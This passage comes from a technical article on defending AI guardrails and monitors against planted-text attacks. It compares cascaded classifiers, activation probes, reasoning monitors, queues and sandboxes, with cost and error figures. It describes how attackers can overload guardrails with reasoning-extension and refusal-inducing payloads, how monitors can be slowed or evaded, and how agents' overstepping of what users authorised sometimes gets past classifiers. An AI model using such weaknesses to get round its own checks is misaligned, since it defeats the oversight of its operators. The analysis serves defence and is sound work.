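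|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overstepping missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Written reasoning removed most of the false positives, but it also led the classifier to allow some cases it would otherwise have correctly blocked. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. No whole number of cases out of 52 gives 6.6%, so that figure may be an average over repeated runs.

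Sending only flagged cases to the second stage keeps the average cost down. If the first stage costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and a fraction f of checks go on to the second, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂

If the reasoning stage normally writes 300 tokens and f is 8.5%, the guardrail writes an average of 1 + 0.085 × 300 ≈ 27 tokens per check, about a tenth of what it would write if every action needed reasoning.

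An attacker can try to raise f. Text that makes every action look suspicious would send every check to the reasoning stage, raising the average from 27 tokens to 301, an amplification of 11, even if no analysis became longer. If the text also made each analysis 20 times as long, the amplification would be over 200. That ratio is higher than for a guardrail that always reasons, but the total is about the same, roughly 6,000 tokens per check. The first stage reduces normal token use but not the worst case. It helps most when the attacker's text can't reach it, as in Claude Code.

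The worst case improves if the second stage doesn't write an analysis either. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the computation used by the classifiers that stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The earlier system added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Anthropic first introduced a classifier that reads each reply together with the request, which caught more jailbreaks but used 50% more computation than the earlier system.

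They then put a model about a third of the size in front of it. Every exchange goes through the small model, and about 10% go on to the larger one. If the small model uses 1 unit of compute and the larger one uses 3, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units. An attacker who got every exchange flagged would raise this to 4 units, an amplification of about 3. Zhou and colleagues' payloads produced amplification of 13 to 63 in guardrails that write out their reasoning.

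The last step was to add linear probes. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text. A probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the probe needs almost no extra computation. In the final system, one probe screens everything, and a second probe and a classifier together assess whatever the first one flags.

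| System | Computation, relative to the earlier system | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 1 | 0.38% |
| One classifier that reads request and reply together | 1.5 | |
| Small model first, larger one for flagged cases | about 0.28 | |
| Probe first, probe and classifier for flagged cases | under 0.04 | 0.05% |

The relative costs are calculated from the reductions that Cunningham and colleagues report. If the 23% overhead is the right starting point, the final system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the main model. They measured the 0.05% figure by running the system alongside real traffic. In over 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a single jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

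Similar systems have worked elsewhere. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which the first layer discarded most of the picture with little computation. It also cites several recent projects in which a probe backed by a language model kept most of the language model's accuracy while using little more computation than the probe alone.

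Probes don't generate text, so a reasoning-extension attack can't lengthen their output, but they can still be wrong. Neither the jailbreak tests, which looked for harmful content that got through, nor the low refusal rate on ordinary traffic shows how the system would respond to text designed to cause refusals. The training method may help, because Cunningham and colleagues averaged a probe's score over a run of neighbouring tokens to keep a single odd token from flagging a whole exchange. With a window of 16 tokens, for example, one token scoring +10 among fifteen scoring −2 gives an average of −1.25, which counts as harmless. A very short planted string might have less effect on such a probe, but a full page of false warnings would affect every token in the window.

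Only someone who runs the main model can read its activations, so a company that rents a model through an API can't add its own probe. It is also easier for a probe to recognise talk of weapons than to decide whether a user authorised a particular command. Anthropic's 8.5% figure suggests that some checks on agents still need written reasoning.

Since 7 August 2026, Anthropic has not charged users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the classifier's tokens in Claude Code. An attack that made the classifier write more would therefore slow those users down, but Anthropic would pay for the extra tokens.

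### Watching the reasoning as it happens

An operator can also let the guardrail reason and interrupt it when its reasoning goes wrong. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on the guardrail attack, built a monitor that does this for reasoning models in general. The monitor is a second language model that reads each step of the reasoning as it appears. Its instructions list nine kinds of faulty reasoning, including loops and drifting away from the question. If it finds one, the software stops the reasoning model.

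They tested it with 100 common-sense questions, two small reasoning models and two slowdown attacks, OverThink (the planted-puzzle attack) and Deadlock. Deadlock uses specially crafted token representations to lock the model into repetition, which requires more access than planting a file. The figures are reasoning-token counts relative to normal.

| Model | Attack | No monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
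| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | OverThink | 3.39 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Deadlock | 33.86 | 0.11 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | OverThink | 29.74 | 0.26 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Deadlock | 16.85 | 4.69 |

The longest recorded run was the first model's, at over 428 seconds under Deadlock, and the monitor cut this to less than 4 seconds. But a figure of 0.26 means the model stopped after about a quarter of its normal reasoning, presumably without a finished answer. If the interrupted model were a guardrail, it would give no verdict on the action, and the operator would again have to choose between failing open and failing closed. The monitor saves computation and spares other users the delay, but the agent that read the planted text may still be unable to work.

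The monitor's own computation is missing from these ratios. It rereads all the earlier steps each time it checks a new one, so for n steps of L tokens each it reads

L × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. For 100 steps of 50 tokens, that is 252,500 tokens read to check 5,000. Reusing earlier computation makes this much cheaper than it sounds, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the cost could limit large deployments.

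The reported false-positive rate is 1.04%, or two of 193 correct reasoning chains. If a monitor wrongly interrupted 1.04% of guardrail checks, a task with 30 checks would have a 27% chance of at least one interruption. The rate was measured with a monitor running on Gemini 3 Flash, while the monitor in the slowdown tests ran on GPT-4o. The correct chains were also solutions to mathematics problems. A guardrail that works through the same questions for each kind of risk repeats itself even when working properly, so a monitor might mistake a normal analysis for a loop.

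It is also unclear whether the monitor would detect the attack on guardrails. A monitor can detect when a puzzle leads a model off its subject, but Zhou and colleagues' payloads keep the guardrail on safety analysis, and more than half of their main results involved no loop. Wang and colleagues did not test these payloads.

The monitor needs protection too. Wang and colleagues assume that attackers have no direct access to it, but it reads the original problem, any background material and the first model's reasoning, all of which an attacker may have influenced. The monitor received the reasoning in steps separated by blank lines. In one case they found, a looping model produced no blank lines, so the monitor received the whole loop as a single step. It identified the loop but hit its own output limit while trying to quote the repeated text as evidence. The attack took 41.92 seconds without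 the monitor and 50.06 seconds with it.

According to the abstract, the monitor resists attackers who adapt to it, but the discussion leaves this for further investigation, and the case above supports the more cautious statement. A third model watching the monitor would have the same problem. An ordinary program is a better last line of defence because it can split reasoning into fixed-length pieces, count repeated phrases and stop at a token limit without interpreting the text. Counting repetition would miss long analyses that never loop, so the operator still needs the token limit.

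### Containing the delay

A separate queue for each agent would keep one agent's stalled check from delaying the others. Zhou and colleagues' four workers shared a guardrail that handled checks one at a time, so one poisoned worker delayed the other three. They did not test separate queues, but the benefit follows from how queues work.

Strict separation makes ordinary checks slower. Suppose a shared guardrail takes one second per check and a check arrives every two seconds on average. The formula for waiting times gives an average wait of 0.5 seconds, so a check finishes after 1.5 seconds. If the operator divides the same hardware equally among four agents, each agent's share takes four seconds per check and receives one every eight seconds. A check then waits two seconds on average and finishes after six. Separation protects the agents during an attack, but checks take four times as long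 the rest of the time.

Letting agents take turns on shared hardware avoids most of this cost, since an idle agent's share goes to the others. The server must be able to run several checks at once or pause a long one; otherwise, the next agent will still have to wait for the long check to finish.

Quotas limit how much any one user can consume. They should count tokens or computing time rather than requests, because a small share of slow requests can take up most of a service's capacity, as in Liu and colleagues' simulation. Planted text, however, uses up the quota of the developer whose agent reads it, so the developer loses service while the attacker's own quota is untouched. If thousands of agents read the same popular README, each might stay within its quota while together they overload the service.

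Operators can also call the guardrail model less often, as Claude Code does with fixed rules and Codex does with a sandbox. Claude Code lets edits inside the project run without a check because the developer can review and reverse them. Planted text can't slow a rule that checks only a tool's name or a file's location.

Fixed rules let through whatever their writers didn't anticipate. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks that were deliberately unclear about what the user had authorised. Across 253 actions that changed something, auto mode missed 81.0% of those it should have blocked, largely because file edits had skipped the classifier. The tasks were much harder than ordinary use, so this figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, but it does show that actions that skip the classifier can still do harm.

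Users also write rules that are too broad. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as one allowing any Python program. Auto mode suspends these rules while it is on, which sends more actions to the classifier. Sandboxes are stricter, but Anthropic says they take a lot of work to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation.

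A late or mistaken verdict does less harm if the software can undo the action. The experiments in *Shall We Approve?* used a set-up that rolls back a command if the approval system blocks it. An agent in such a system could in principle keep working on a copy of the project while a slow check finishes. Rollback works for changes to local files, but not for a message the agent has sent or a payment it has made.

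| Defence | Attack addressed | Residual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Injection detectors and perplexity filters | Refusal-inducing attacks that use odd strings or open commands | Miss fluent payloads and believable false warnings |
| Plausibility and fake-news checks | False warnings in documents | Most warnings still work |
| Second check on refusals | False warnings in documents | The second check reads the same false evidence |
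| Random changes to the input | Short refusal-inducing strings | Most harmful content gets through and false positives rise |
| Removing tool results from the guardrail's input | Both attacks, when the text is in a file or web page | The guardrail can't see where a detail came from, and the agent may copy planted text into a command |
| Brief outputs | Reasoning-extension attacks | More wrongful blocks on agent actions |
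| Cheap first stage, reasoning on flagged cases | Reasoning-extension attacks on checks that the first stage passes | Text that triggers the first stage reaches the expensive one |
| Probes on the main model's activations | Reasoning-extension attacks | Only whoever runs the model can add them, and they can still block wrongly |
| Monitor that interrupts reasoning | Loops and off-topic reasoning | Leaves no verdict, and planted text can slow the monitor |
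| Separate queues and quotas | Delay that spreads to other agents | The agent that read the text still waits |
| Sandboxes and fixed permissions | Both attacks, by reducing the number of checks | Harmful actions inside the permitted area go unchecked |
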